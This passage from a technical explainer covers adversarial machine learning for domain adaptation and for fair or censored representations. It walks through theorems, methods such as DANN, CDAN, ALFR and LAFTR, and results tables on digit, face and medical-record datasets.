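The proof uses the triangle inequality, which the square root of this divergence satisfies. The distance from the source labels to the target labels is at most the sum of the distances from the source labels to the source predictions, from the source predictions to the target predictions, and from the target predictions to the target labels. The first and third distances are at most √ε_S and √ε_T. The second is at most √JS(z), because predictions computed from z cannot differ more between the domains than z does. Since √ε_S + √ε_T is at most √(2(ε_S + ε_T)), rearranging gives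 the theorem.

For label rates of 0.5 and 0.9, JS(y) is 0.147. If the representations match exactly, JS(z) is 0, and by the theorem the errors sum to at least 0.073. The elementary argument gives a lower bound of 0.4. For exact matching, the theorem's bound is never more than half the elementary one, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds the total variation distance.

When matching is only partial, the theorem's lower bound falls to zero once JS(z) reaches 0.147. At that point, with equally many samples from each domain, an ideal adversary's loss is about 0.59, compared with 0.693 for guessing. The elementary argument also extends to partial matching. If the class H contains the predictor, the predictor's positive rates in the two domains differ by at most ½ d_H, so the errors sum to at least 0.4 − ½ d_H.

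Both limits arise because the correct label itself helps to predict the domain. Someone who guesses "target" for every malignant sample and "source" for every benign one is wrong on 10% of target samples and 50% of source samples, a balanced error of 0.3. If no one can predict the domain that well from z, then z must lack some information about the label.

In the first example, the label rate is 0.5 in both domains, so both limits are zero even though the errors sum to 1. Equal label rates therefore do not guarantee that the classes match.

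### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four pairs of digit datasets from MNIST, USPS and SVHN, which contain the digits in different proportions. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. Without target labels, an engineer could not have seen the peak or known when to stop training.

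Accuracy should decline if the encoder approaches invariance while the label shares differ, but long adversarial training could also lower accuracy for other reasons. For a more direct test, Zhao and colleagues removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapted to the full USPS dataset. If the classes were otherwise equal in size, these digits would make up 23% of the source and 50% of the target, so with exact invariance the source and target errors would sum to at least 0.27. Accuracy again rose and then fell, and the effect was stronger than before. They also used a more powerful network, so the larger label shift may not explain the whole difference.

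Johansson and colleagues removed whole digits from the target. With equal class sizes, removing three of the ten digits creates a label gap of 0.3. In their first test, both domains were MNIST, so the source covered the target and no adaptation was necessary. DANN did steadily worse as they removed more digits. In their second test, the target was MNIST-M. DANN helped when the label shift was small, but as the shift grew, it eventually did no better than a network trained only on the source.

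They then kept DANN's encoder fixed and trained a new task predictor on target labels. The new predictor was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on the target. The encoder had therefore kept the information needed to recognise the digits, but the predictor trained on the source had learned the wrong rule for using it. The same is true of the shifted encoder in the first example, where a predictor trained on the target would be perfect.

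### Showing the adversary the predicted class

One response is to have the adversary compare the domains class by class. The target data has no labels, so *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses the task predictor's class probabilities instead. Its method, CDAN, which was also used in the speech experiments, multiplies every entry of z by every class probability and gives the adversary all the products.

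When z has 100 entries and there are ten digits, the adversary receives ten blocks of 100 products. If the predictor is certain that an image is a 3, the block for 3 contains z and the other nine contain zeros. The adversary can then easily compare the predicted 3s of one domain with those of the other. If the full list would exceed 4,096 products, CDAN shortens it by multiplying random combinations of the entries by random combinations of the probabilities.

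Because the predictions can be wrong, a variant weights each example in the adversary's loss by 1 + exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the example's predicted class probabilities. With ten digit classes, the weight ranges from 2 for a fully confident prediction to 1.1 for an even split, so the least confident predictions count a little over half as much as the most confident ones.

Long and colleagues compared CDAN with DANN on three collections of object images, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives average target accuracy in per cent.

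| Dataset | Classes | Source only | DANN | CDAN | CDAN with entropy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageCLEF-DA | 12 | 80.7 | 85.0 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| Office-31 | 31 | 76.1 | 82.2 | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| Office-Home | 65 | 46.1 | 57.6 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

The weighted version beats DANN by 2.7 points on the dataset with 12 classes and by 8.2 points on the one with 65. Long and colleagues suggest that matching without regard to class does more harm when there are many classes, but these datasets also differ in other ways. Simply concatenating the probabilities with z did not work well.

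But CDAN does not solve the problem in the first example. The network computes its class probabilities from z, so if z has the same distribution in both domains, the products do too. With the shifted target, the predictor outputs 1 above 0.5 in both domains, and CDAN's adversary stays at chance although every target prediction is wrong. The class probabilities sum to 1, so adding the products over the classes gives back z. An ideal adversary can therefore learn exactly as much from the products as from z, and CDAN's advantage must come from making differences easier for a real adversary to find. Consistent with this, Long and colleagues measured a smaller proxy A-distance between the domains with CDAN than with DANN.

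CDAN's guarantee holds only if β is small and the adversary can represent the relevant differences. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* that the label-rate limit also applies to CDAN. Despite these limits, *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) uses CDAN instead of DANN because matching only the overall distribution can be insufficient when the data form several clusters.

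### Weighting the source classes

Instead of invariance, Tachet des Combes and colleagues aim for **generalized label shift**, which means that p(z|y) is the same in both domains for every label y. Malignant samples should have the same distribution of z at both hospitals, and so should benign samples, but the proportion of malignant samples may differ between hospitals. Ordinary label shift requires the same of the raw inputs, which is unrealistic for scans and photographs.

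This aim conflicts with invariance when the label rates differ. In the tissue example, the source is an even mixture of malignant and benign representations, while the target is 90% malignant. If each class has the same distribution in both hospitals, the two mixtures can be equal only if malignant and benign samples also have the same distribution as each other. In that case, z contains no information about the label. Luo and Ren (2024) prove this for any number of classes in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, provided no class distribution is a linear combination of the others.

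The solution is to reweight the source before matching it to the target. Each class is weighted by its share of the target divided by its share of the source, here 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for malignant and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for benign. A malignant source sample then counts nine times as much as a benign one in the adversary's loss, which makes the source effectively 90% malignant, like the target.

The target shares are unknown, but an engineer can estimate the weights from the predictor's mistakes. Suppose it is right for 90% of each class. It will call 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the target samples malignant. On the source, 45% of all samples are malignant and predicted malignant, and 5% are benign but predicted malignant. The weights must therefore satisfy two equations:

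- 0.45 w₁ + 0.05 w₀ = 0.82
- 0.05 w₁ + 0.45 w₀ = 0.18

The solution gives the correct weights, w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = 0.2. Tachet des Combes and colleagues update these estimates after every epoch and also weight the task loss so that every class counts equally.

They tested the method on the original datasets and on versions in which they kept only 30% of the source examples from the first half of the classes. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

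| Dataset | Source only | DANN | DANN, estimated weights | DANN, true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| Digits, reduced | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| VisDA | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| VisDA, reduced | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Office-Home, reduced | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

The weights help most when the label shift is large. On the reduced digits, weighting only the adversary's loss with the true weights raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while weighting only the task loss raised it to 84.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from changing what the adversary compares. Weights also improved CDAN, from 88.2% to 93.2% on the reduced digits and from 60.2% to 65.8% on the reduced VisDA. For every run, Tachet des Combes and colleagues report the highest target accuracy reached during training, which requires target labels and favours DANN because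 its accuracy later declines.

If generalized label shift holds, the source and target errors sum to at most twice the predictor's error on its worst source class, which an engineer can measure. But matching the reweighted source to the target guarantees generalized label shift only if the representation space divides into separate regions, one per class, with each class in the same region in both domains. The first example violates this condition because the region above 0.5 holds label 1 from the source and label 0 from the target. The estimated weights in that example are both 1, so reweighting changes nothing.

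### How far the corrections go

*RLSbench* (2023), a broader comparison, found less benefit from weighting. It tested adaptation methods on problems where both the label shares and the appearance of each class change. Common methods often beat a source-only classifier when the label shares stayed the same, but fell below it when those shares changed severely. IW-CDANN, an importance-weighted conditional adversarial network, also often failed to beat the source-only classifier. Existing methods improved significantly on that classifier when combined with two simpler corrections. The first samples training batches so that the classes are balanced, using predicted labels for the target. The second then adjusts the final classifier to the estimated target shares.

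Luo and Ren argue that correcting for generalized label shift is both sufficient and necessary. If each class has the same distribution in both domains and the weights are correct, every classifier's weighted source error equals its target error. An encoder cannot achieve this alone under label shift, because it cannot change how common each label is. But accurate predictions do not always require the correction. By their own results, if the matched classes do not overlap, some classifier makes no mistakes in either domain, whatever the weights.

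Their experiments compare the parts of the correction, using a kernel-based distance in place of an adversary. They varied the label shift by keeping between 10% and 90% of the source examples in some classes. The table gives target accuracy in per cent. (Their text describes these as VisDA runs, but the caption names Office-Home.)

| Method | 10% kept (label gap 0.44) | 90% kept (label gap 0.19) | Average over nine levels |
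|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights only | 56.8 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Matching overall distributions | 55.3 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Matching within classes | 65.4 | 71.4 | 69.9 |
| Matching within classes, with weights | 66.5 | 72.8 | 71.4 |

Here, matching within classes accounts for most of the improvement, and the weights add only 1.5 points on average. The weights mattered more for Tachet des Combes and colleagues, probably because DANN matches only the overall distribution, which label shift distorts directly.

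Luo and Ren need target labels to match within classes, so they use the network's own predictions, but the guarantee applies to the true labels. In the first example, the network would label every target input above 0.5 as a 1. These inputs would exactly match the source inputs with label 1, so matching them would not change the encoder.

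## Censoring a sensitive attribute

Edwards and Storkey call their method for censoring a sensitive attribute adversarial learned fair representations (ALFR).

### Four networks and three terms

ALFR adds a decoder to the usual encoder, task predictor and adversary. The decoder tries to reconstruct the input x from the representation z. The loss has three terms, each with its own weight:

L = αC + βD + γE

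- **C** is the average squared difference between x and its reconstruction. Lowering it preserves general information about the input.
- **D** is the adversary's cross-entropy with a minus sign. It is near 0 when the adversary predicts gender almost perfectly and −0.693 when it can only guess between two equal groups. Lowering it removes information about the sensitive attribute.
- **E** is the task predictor's cross-entropy. Lowering it preserves the information needed to predict the label y.

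The weights set the trade-off between these aims. Suppose a change to the encoder raises the adversary's loss by 0.15 and the task predictor's by 0.05, and leaves the reconstruction loss unchanged. L then changes by −0.15β + 0.05γ, so training favours the change if β is more than a third of γ.

An engineer sets γ to zero when there is no label to predict, for example when only removing writing from a photograph. Setting α to zero suits a representation that will serve a single task. The loss then has the same form as in domain-adversarial training, with β in place of λ, except that every example has a task label. A positive α is useful if other people will reuse z for other tasks, or if the decoder's output must stay readable as a record, a need that Edwards and Storkey mention for regulated fields. Only E requires task labels, so examples without them can still contribute to the other two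 terms.

Let θ stand for the weights of the encoder, decoder and task predictor, φ for the adversary's weights and μ for the learning rate. Training draws a new batch at each step and alternates between two updates:

- **Adversary's turn:** φ ← φ + μ ∂L/∂φ
- **Turn of the other three networks:** θ ← θ − μ ∂L/∂θ

The adversary performs gradient ascent on L because D is the negative of the adversary's loss. The paper's pseudo-code also uses α for the learning rate, and it swaps θ and φ on the left of these updates, so following it literally would overwrite the encoder's weights with the adversary's. Edwards and Storkey sometimes got better results by skipping the adversary's update when its accuracy exceeded a threshold such as 90%, and the other networks' updates when that accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%.

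### Income and hospital readmission

Edwards and Storkey compared ALFR with the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues on two datasets.

| | Adult | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 45,222 | about 100,000 |
| Attributes per record | 102 | 235 |
| Label to predict | Income above $50,000 | Readmission to hospital |
| Sensitive attribute | Gender | Race (Caucasian or not) |
| Records used for training | 35,000 | 80,000 |

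They scored each model by its accuracy minus t times the gap in positive rates between the groups. The weight t sets how many points of accuracy a one-point reduction in the gap is worth. If one model has 84% accuracy and a gap of 18 points, and another has 80% accuracy and a gap of 2 points, the first scores higher when t is below 0.25 and the second when t is above it.

For each method, they trained 100 models with randomly chosen settings. In ALFR, α was fixed at 0.05, while β varied between 0 and 50 and γ between 0 and 10. For each t between 0 and 3, they picked the model with the best score on validation data and evaluated it on test data. They repeated this on five random splits of each dataset.

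ALFR had the higher average score at every t on both datasets. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero at most values of t on Adult and up to a t of about 2 on Diabetes. Each interval is based on only five differences, and the five splits reuse the same people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The older method often got stuck during training, but Edwards and Storkey got good results from it with enough attempts.

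The ratio β/(β + γ) is the weight on hiding gender as a share of the combined weight on hiding gender and predicting income. On Adult, the gap in positive rates fell roughly linearly as this ratio rose, until further increases in β made little difference.

Raff and Sylvester list ALFR's published result on Adult as 82.5% accuracy with a gap of 0.1 points, compared with 70.2% and 0.06 points for the method of Zemel and colleagues. But they could not replicate ALFR's figures. Knobbout also had trouble with ALFR. He trained it without a task predictor to hide whether a film review was positive, then trained new classifiers to recover this. The stronger classifier was right 81% of the time without censoring and 65% at best after ALFR, with the latter varying by about 13 points over ten runs. Knobbout's own version adds dampening and *stacking*, in which he freezes a trained encoder and trains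 another one on its output. With three encoders, accuracy fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and varied by only 3 points. His version also reconstructed the reviews' features more accurately than ALFR did.

### Removing text from photographs

Edwards and Storkey's second use of the method has no task predictor. They reduced 10,168 photographs of faces to greyscale images of 100 by 80 pixels and printed text at a random place on half of the training images. The sensitive attribute is whether an image contains text. The adversary takes the reconstructed image as input instead of a hidden layer, because the recipient will get the reconstructed image.

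A simpler approach would train a network on pairs, each with the same photograph with and without text. Such pairs are hard to collect for real licence plates or doctors' annotations. ALFR needs only one pile of pictures with text and another without. Its encoder and decoder work on patches of 5 by 5 pixels:

1. A small classifier, trained beforehand, estimates the probability that a patch contains text.
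2. If the probability is 0.7 or less, the system copies the patch unchanged.
3. Otherwise, an autoencoder redraws the patch.
4. The adversary looks at the whole reassembled picture and predicts whether the original had text on it.

The network could defeat the adversary by removing text from the pictures that have it or by adding text to those that don't. The copying rule largely prevents the latter, because the system mostly copies clean patches.

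The resulting faces looked plausible but had visible flaws when enlarged. The paper shows sample pictures but reports no error for the 49 test photographs. The researchers also used 200 paired photographs to choose the settings, so the method still relied on some paired data. Printed text covers only a small area, whereas an attribute like gender affects the whole face. Edwards and Storkey describe removing gender from a face as a harder problem for later work.

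### Giving the encoder the attribute

*Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) gives the encoder the variable it should hide, so that the encoder can correct for that variable's effect. For example, an encoder given a measure of how dark a photograph is can brighten it.

For example, let the brightness of a pixel be x = u + s, where u is the shade of the surface and s is the light. The two are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to find u and hide s.

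| Shade u | Light s | Brightness x | x − s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

An encoder that receives both x and s can output x − s, which equals u and reveals nothing about the light. It cannot compute this from x alone. In weak light x is 0 or 1, and in strong light it is 1 or 2, so z can have the same distribution in both only if the encoder treats 0 and 2 alike. But a brightness of 0 means a dark surface and a brightness of 2 means a pale one. z can then reveal only whether x is 1, which is equally likely for both shades, so hiding the light also removes all information about the surface.

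Xie and colleagues distinguish two situations. If the attribute is independent of the label, as lighting is of a person's identity, the encoder can hide the attribute and keep the information about the label, which they call a win-win equilibrium. If the two are related, as age and income are, hiding the attribute also removes information about the label, and the weight on the adversary determines the trade-off. Independence alone does not guarantee a win-win equilibrium, because the encoder may also need access to the attribute, as the pixel example shows. The input must also be equally informative about the label for every value of the attribute. If one kind of lighting left the photographs black, a representation that kept all the information about identity would reveal which photographs were taken in that lighting.

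The method was tested on photographs of 38 people in five lighting conditions, with 190 images for training and 1,096 for testing. A simple classifier predicted the lighting with 96% accuracy from the raw images and 57% from the representation. Accuracy in recognising the person was 89% from the representation, compared with 78% from the raw images and 85% for the best earlier method. The representation therefore hid some of the lighting information while improving recognition, although 57% is still far above the 20% expected from random guessing.

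A translation experiment by Xie and colleagues separates the adversary's effect from that of the extra input. They trained one system to translate both French and German into English. They gave each source language its own encoder, which is one way to supply the attribute, and trained an adversary to identify the language. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better).

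| System | French to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| One shared encoder, no adversary | 35.5 | 27.7 |
| Separate encoders, no adversary | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| One shared encoder, with adversary | 35.4 | 27.7 |
| Separate encoders, with adversary | 36.1 | 28.1 |

Neither change helped on its own, but together they gave a small gain. The drawback of this design is that the encoder needs the attribute for every new input. The attribute is easy to supply when it is the language of a sentence, but a bank that used such an encoder to ignore gender would have to record the gender of each applicant.

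### Attributes that are numbers

Age, unlike lighting condition, can take any value in a range. *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, 2016) handles such attributes with an adversary that outputs a probability density instead of a few probabilities. The adversary has 15 outputs, which give the means, widths and weights of five bell curves. The weighted sum of these curves is the density over the attribute's possible values, and the adversary's loss is the negative logarithm of the density at the true value.

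Their adversary sees only the task predictor's final score, not z, so the method suits fairness or robustness better than secrecy.

In the first test, the points of one class are centred on (0, 0) and those of the other on (1, 1 + a), where the attribute a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Points of the second class are easier to recognise when a is large, so an ordinary classifier's scores depend strongly on a. After adversarial training, the distributions of scores for a = −1, 0 and 1 were almost the same. The adversary's loss approached 1.419, the lowest loss possible when predicting a without seeing the score. The classifier lost some accuracy because no classifier in this problem can be both as accurate as possible and independent of a.

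The second test by Louppe and colleagues shows that such a loss can be worthwhile. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider look for sprays of particles from W bosons among far more common sprays from other sources. Other proton collisions at the same moment, called pileup, add stray particles to both kinds. Louppe and colleagues used a binary attribute, either no pileup or an average of 50 extra collisions, and hid it only among the common sprays. The expected statistical significance of a discovery rose from 7 without an adversary to about 7.8 with λ = 10. With λ = 500 the peak significance fell again because the classifier lost too much accuracy. They report that another group later used the method successfully with a continuous attribute, the mass of the spray.

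### Several attributes at once

Hiding a person's race from a classifier can make it rely more on their gender, or vice versa. Raff and Sylvester trained a gradient-reversal network on the Diabetes data to predict readmission. The gap between groups is the difference in their average predictions, in percentage points.

| Attributes hidden | Accuracy | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
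| None | 62.9% | 4.18 | 4.58 |
| Race | 58.4% | 0.20 | 7.13 |
| Gender | 59.4% | 7.85 | 0.45 |
| Both | 59.8% | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Hiding only race increased the gap between men and women by more than half, and hiding only gender nearly doubled the gap by race. Hiding both reduced both gaps to less than half a point, with slightly better accuracy than hiding either one. But in a version that reconstructs the input instead of predicting readmission, hiding only race reduced the gender gap from 2.75 to 2.01 points.

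Gaps can be small by race and by gender but large for a combination of the two. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of white men, white women, black men and black women as applicants, and approves all the white men and black women but nobody else. It approves half of each race and half of each gender, but no white women or black men.

To prevent this, the adversary can predict the combination as a single variable. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao and colleagues, 2019) does this on the Adult dataset, combining gender with the six values of the "relationship" column into one attribute with 12 possible values. At the strongest censoring, a classifier could predict the combination with 41% accuracy, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common one. Income accuracy was still about 79%, but always predicting a low income would give about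 75%, so the censoring had also removed much of the information useful for predicting income.

### Tasks that are not yet known

Kairouz and colleagues designed their method for an organisation that publishes data without knowing how others will use it. Their encoder outputs an altered version of the input in the same format. Because the later task is unknown, they require only that the average distortion, such as the squared change per pixel, stays below a limit D. Within that limit, the encoder makes the sensitive attribute as hard to predict as possible.

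ALFR with γ = 0 has the same two aims but weighs them against each other. In the method described here, the engineer chooses the distortion limit D instead of the weight α, and training adds a penalty that applies only when the distortion exceeds D and grows steeper as training goes on. Knobbout proposes the reverse, fixing how well the adversary may do and then minimizing the distortion.

They proved which encoder is best in a simple case, where the data in each group follow a normal distribution and the encoder may only add random noise and a constant. For example, suppose there are two measurements, each with a variance of 1, whose means are (2, 1) in one group and (−2, −1) in the other, and the distortion limit is 5. The optimal encoder adds noise with a variance of 3.67 to the first measurement and 1.33 to the second, because the groups differ more on the first. This lowers the accuracy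 of the best possible guess about the group from 98.7% to 87.2%. In a similar test with 32 measurements, a trained network came within about 0.7 points of the optimum.

An encoder that also receives the attribute could do far better in this example. It could subtract each group's own mean, which adds exactly 5 units of distortion and makes the two groups identical. On the Adult data, however, Kairouz and colleagues found that giving the encoder the attribute helped only when the censoring was light.

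In practice, the published data are only approximately independent of the attribute, so later decisions satisfy demographic parity only approximately. On more than 20,000 face photographs, the encoder reduced accuracy in predicting gender from 94% to about 62%, compared with 54.6% for always answering "male". The encoded photographs remained useful for two tasks that played no part in training. A classifier could identify ethnicity with 74% accuracy, about 86% of its original level, and the average error in predicting age rose from 7.2 years to 8.7. At moderate distortion, some faces appeared to be the opposite gender, and at higher distortion many were blurred.

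The limit on distortion does not preserve the details needed for every task. A doctor looking for a small mark on the skin might find it gone even though few pixels had changed.

### Recent results on faces and records

Face recognition is a hard case because the task conflicts with the censoring. A face recognition system stores a list of numbers for each person, called a template, and compares templates to decide whether two photographs show the same person. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) point out that a template which identifies a person with certainty also determines that person's gender. An attacker who already has a labelled template of someone can find their gender by matching. Censoring can therefore protect only people the attacker has no data on, and it must reduce recognition accuracy somewhat.

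TEMPER leaves the recognition network unchanged and trains a linear map that shortens its templates. The map makes the adversary's output as uncertain as possible about gender, while a second loss term keeps templates of the same person about as similar as they were. The adversary also trains on older templates, so that the map cannot hide gender information in a part of the template that the adversary no longer uses.

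Öztürk and colleagues compared it with ten earlier methods. They set the system to accept one in 1,000 comparisons between different people and measured how many comparisons of the same person it accepted. They then looked at settings where the best of several newly trained attackers predicted gender with at most 52.5% balanced accuracy.

| Method | Same-person comparisons accepted |
|---|---|
| No censoring (attackers reach 96.0%) | 97.6% |
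| TEMPER | 82.4% |
| Best earlier method | 76.7% |
| Shortening the templates without regard to gender | 5.1% |

Every method's settings were chosen on the test data, which favours methods with many settings, and TEMPER had several dozen. Two earlier methods that also train against a classifier never brought the attackers below 70%. A basic version of TEMPER accepted 77.4% of same-person comparisons when training began from the main directions of variation in the templates, but only 1.7% when it began from random weights.

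The result for ethnicity is weaker. TEMPER accepted 79.6% of same-person comparisons while attackers predicted ethnicity with close to 25% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing among four groups. But when the attackers trained on people from the same collection as the test photographs, their accuracy exceeded the researchers' near-chance limit of 27.5% in every ethnicity setting tried. In one setting with milder censoring, it rose from 36.2% to 53.4%.

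For records about people, *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* lets the user choose the largest acceptable gap in positive rates between groups and a level of confidence. It trains an encoder on one part of the data, fixes it, and trains a new adversary to predict the attribute. It then measures the gap in the adversary's predictions on the rest of the data and adds a margin for sampling error. If the total exceeds the limit, the user gets no encoder. On three datasets, each of six earlier methods either broke the limit at least a tenth of the time or predicted less accurately. The guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, which training can only approximate.

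Censoring free text is harder still. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) studies a language model that summarizes patients' records and passes on its internal representations. It reports that adversarial training reduced the accuracy of a new gender classifier only from 76.9% to 70.0%, where guessing gives 50%. The summaries remained similar in quality.

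## Fairness criteria and their cost in accuracy

Most of the adversaries described so far try to predict the sensitive attribute across the whole population, which pushes decisions towards demographic parity. For equalized odds or equal opportunity, an engineer can keep the same networks and change the data given to the adversary.

### Matching the adversary to the criterion

| What the adversary sees | People it trains on | Criterion satisfied if an ideal adversary fails |
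|---|---|---|
| Prediction or representation | Everyone | Demographic parity |
| Prediction or representation, and the true label | Everyone | Equalized odds |
| Prediction or representation | Only those with y = 1 | Equal opportunity |

All three rows follow from the fact that an ideal adversary's loss is a conditional entropy.

- **Demographic parity:** an adversary that sees only the prediction ŷ has a loss of H(S|Ŷ). This is lower than H(S) unless ŷ and s are independent. If the loss equals H(S), both groups therefore have the same positive rate.
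- **Equalized odds:** an adversary that also sees the label y has a loss of H(S|Ŷ,Y). It could reach H(S|Y) by ignoring the prediction. If it does no better than that, ŷ and s are independent among people with the same label, so both groups have the same true-positive and false-positive rates.
- **Equal opportunity:** among people with y = 1, the argument for demographic parity shows that both groups have the same positive rate, which is here the true-positive rate.

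If the adversary takes the representation z as input instead of ŷ, the same argument applies to z, and the criterion holds for every decision computed from z.

Rule A of the hypothetical bank satisfies equalized odds but approves 56% of men and 38% of women, so a decision alone gives some information about the applicant's gender. It adds no information about gender if we already know whether the applicant would repay. Two thirds of the people who would repay are men, both among those approved (48 of 72) and among those rejected (12 of 18). Of those who would default, 36% are men in both groups. An adversary given the repayment label as well as the decision would therefore not push the bank away from rule A, but one given only the decision would.

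The label helps predict gender here, so an adversary for equalized odds can beat chance even after training has succeeded. The engineer should therefore compare the adversary's loss with that of a classifier that sees only the label.

### An adversary that reads the prediction

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, give the adversary the task predictor's output probability, plus the true label if the aim is equalized odds. They also change the update. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and a the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights. Ordinary adversarial training moves the weights in the direction −g + λa. Zhang and colleagues add a projection:

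step = −g + proj_a g + λa

Here proj_a g is the part of g that lies along a. Suppose the predictor has two weights, with g = (1, 2), a = (1, 0) and λ = 0.5. The ordinary step is (−0.5, −2). Its first entry is negative, so the step moves against a. This lowers the adversary's loss and makes gender easier to predict. Removing the projection from g adds (1, 0) to the step, making it (0.5, −2). The new step raises the adversary's loss and still lowers the task loss.

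The projection leaves only the part of the task step at right angles to a, so only the λa term changes the adversary's loss. This holds only for small steps and for the current adversary. The projection removes the part along a even when that part would have increased the adversary's loss, so it sometimes discards useful progress.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if training converges, the adversary gains nothing from the prediction. The proof assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's, which they say does not hold for most neural networks.

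They tested equalized odds on the Adult data, using logistic regression as the predictor. The first two rows of the table show their error rates, and the third is calculated from their counts.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False-negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Predicted to have a high income | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

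Both error rates became nearly equal for men and women, and accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But high-earning women gained almost nothing. The false-negative rates converged because the predictor missed 222 more high-earning men. It made 249 more errors overall, 191 of them on women, mostly low earners it now classified as high earners. The gap in positive rates fell from 17 points to 10, and equalized odds does not require it to fall further.

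Training was difficult, and without adjustments the models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues got better results by increasing λ with the square root of the number of steps while reducing the predictor's learning rate. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses no adversary and penalizes only the gap in positive rates. It avoids penalties for equalized odds because conditioning on the label makes training more complex and possibly less stable.

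### A guarantee for later users

An adversary that receives only the prediction offers no protection if someone else later builds a new predictor on the same representation. Madras and colleagues want to guard against later users who ignore fairness or even want to discriminate, so the adversary in their method, LAFTR (learned adversarially fair and transferable representations), receives the representation z.

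LAFTR replaces the adversary's cross-entropy with a score. For demographic parity, the score is the share of women whose gender the adversary predicts correctly, plus the same share for men, minus 1. It is 0 for an adversary that always gives the same answer and 1 for one that is always right. The adversary tries to raise the score and the encoder tries to lower it. The other criteria need only small changes:

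- For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the label y. LAFTR computes one score among people with y = 0 and another among people with y = 1, and adds them.
- For equal opportunity, it uses only one of these two scores. Madras and colleagues use the one for y = 0, so their version equalizes false-positive rates instead of true-positive rates.

The ideal adversary's score is an upper limit on the unfairness of any later decision rule that uses only z. For demographic parity, this is Edwards and Storkey's lemma again, since the adversary could use the decision itself as its guess about gender. For equalized odds, it could do the same separately for each label, reversing the guess where that works better. Its score for each label would then equal the rule's gap in positive rates between the genders among people with that label. If the ideal adversary scores 0.04 for y = 0 and 0.07 for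 y = 1, the rule's gaps in the two error rates can add up to at most 0.11.

Madras and colleagues chose this score because cross-entropy can be a poor training objective for the adversary when one group is much larger than the other. However, the score is harder to optimize by gradient descent.

*Learning Controllable Fair Representations* reports how LAFTR, trained on Adult for each criterion in turn, does on all three. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. The gap for equalized odds is the sum of the gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates.

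| LAFTR trained for | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Equal opportunity gap (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 2.9 | 24.4 | 2.7 |
| Equalized odds | 12.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Equal opportunity | 9.8 | 15.4 | 2.2 |

Each version has the smallest gap on the criterion it was trained for. Training for demographic parity left an equalized odds gap of 24.4 points, nearly all of it in the false-negative rates. In their own experiments, Madras and colleagues found that each version was usually the most accurate when the gap on its own criterion was small. The advantage was inconsistent at larger gaps, which they attribute to unstable training.

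The guarantee for later users was tested on insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients. The sensitive attribute was whether a patient was over 70, and the original label was whether the patient had a nonzero score on the Charlson index, which estimates the risk of death.

1. They trained an encoder with an adversary for equalized odds and a decoder that reconstructs the record. They left out the task predictor because this worked better.
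2. They froze the encoder.
3. For each of ten medical conditions, they trained an ordinary classifier on the representation to predict whether the patient had filed a claim for that condition.

LAFTR gave the fairest predictions for seven of the ten conditions. Its equalized odds gap averaged 16 points across all ten, compared with 26 for classifiers trained directly on the records. The gap averaged 23 points with representations from a network that had a fairness penalty on its predictions, and 25 with those from a network whose adversary saw only the prediction and the label. These two methods had made the networks' own predictions fairer but removed little sensitive information from the representations. LAFTR lost only slightly more accuracy than the other methods.

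The theorem does not explain this success because it limits the equalized odds gap only for the original label, the Charlson score. Even if z is independent of age among patients with the same Charlson score, it can still depend on age among patients with the same skin disease. Only the demographic parity guarantee applies to every later task.

That guarantee also depends on an ideal adversary. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that later users with more powerful models may be able to recover the attribute. In the patient records, a new classifier predicted the age group from LAFTR's representation with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 78.5% from the other representations and about 74% from always guessing the more common group.

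### The adversary's training data

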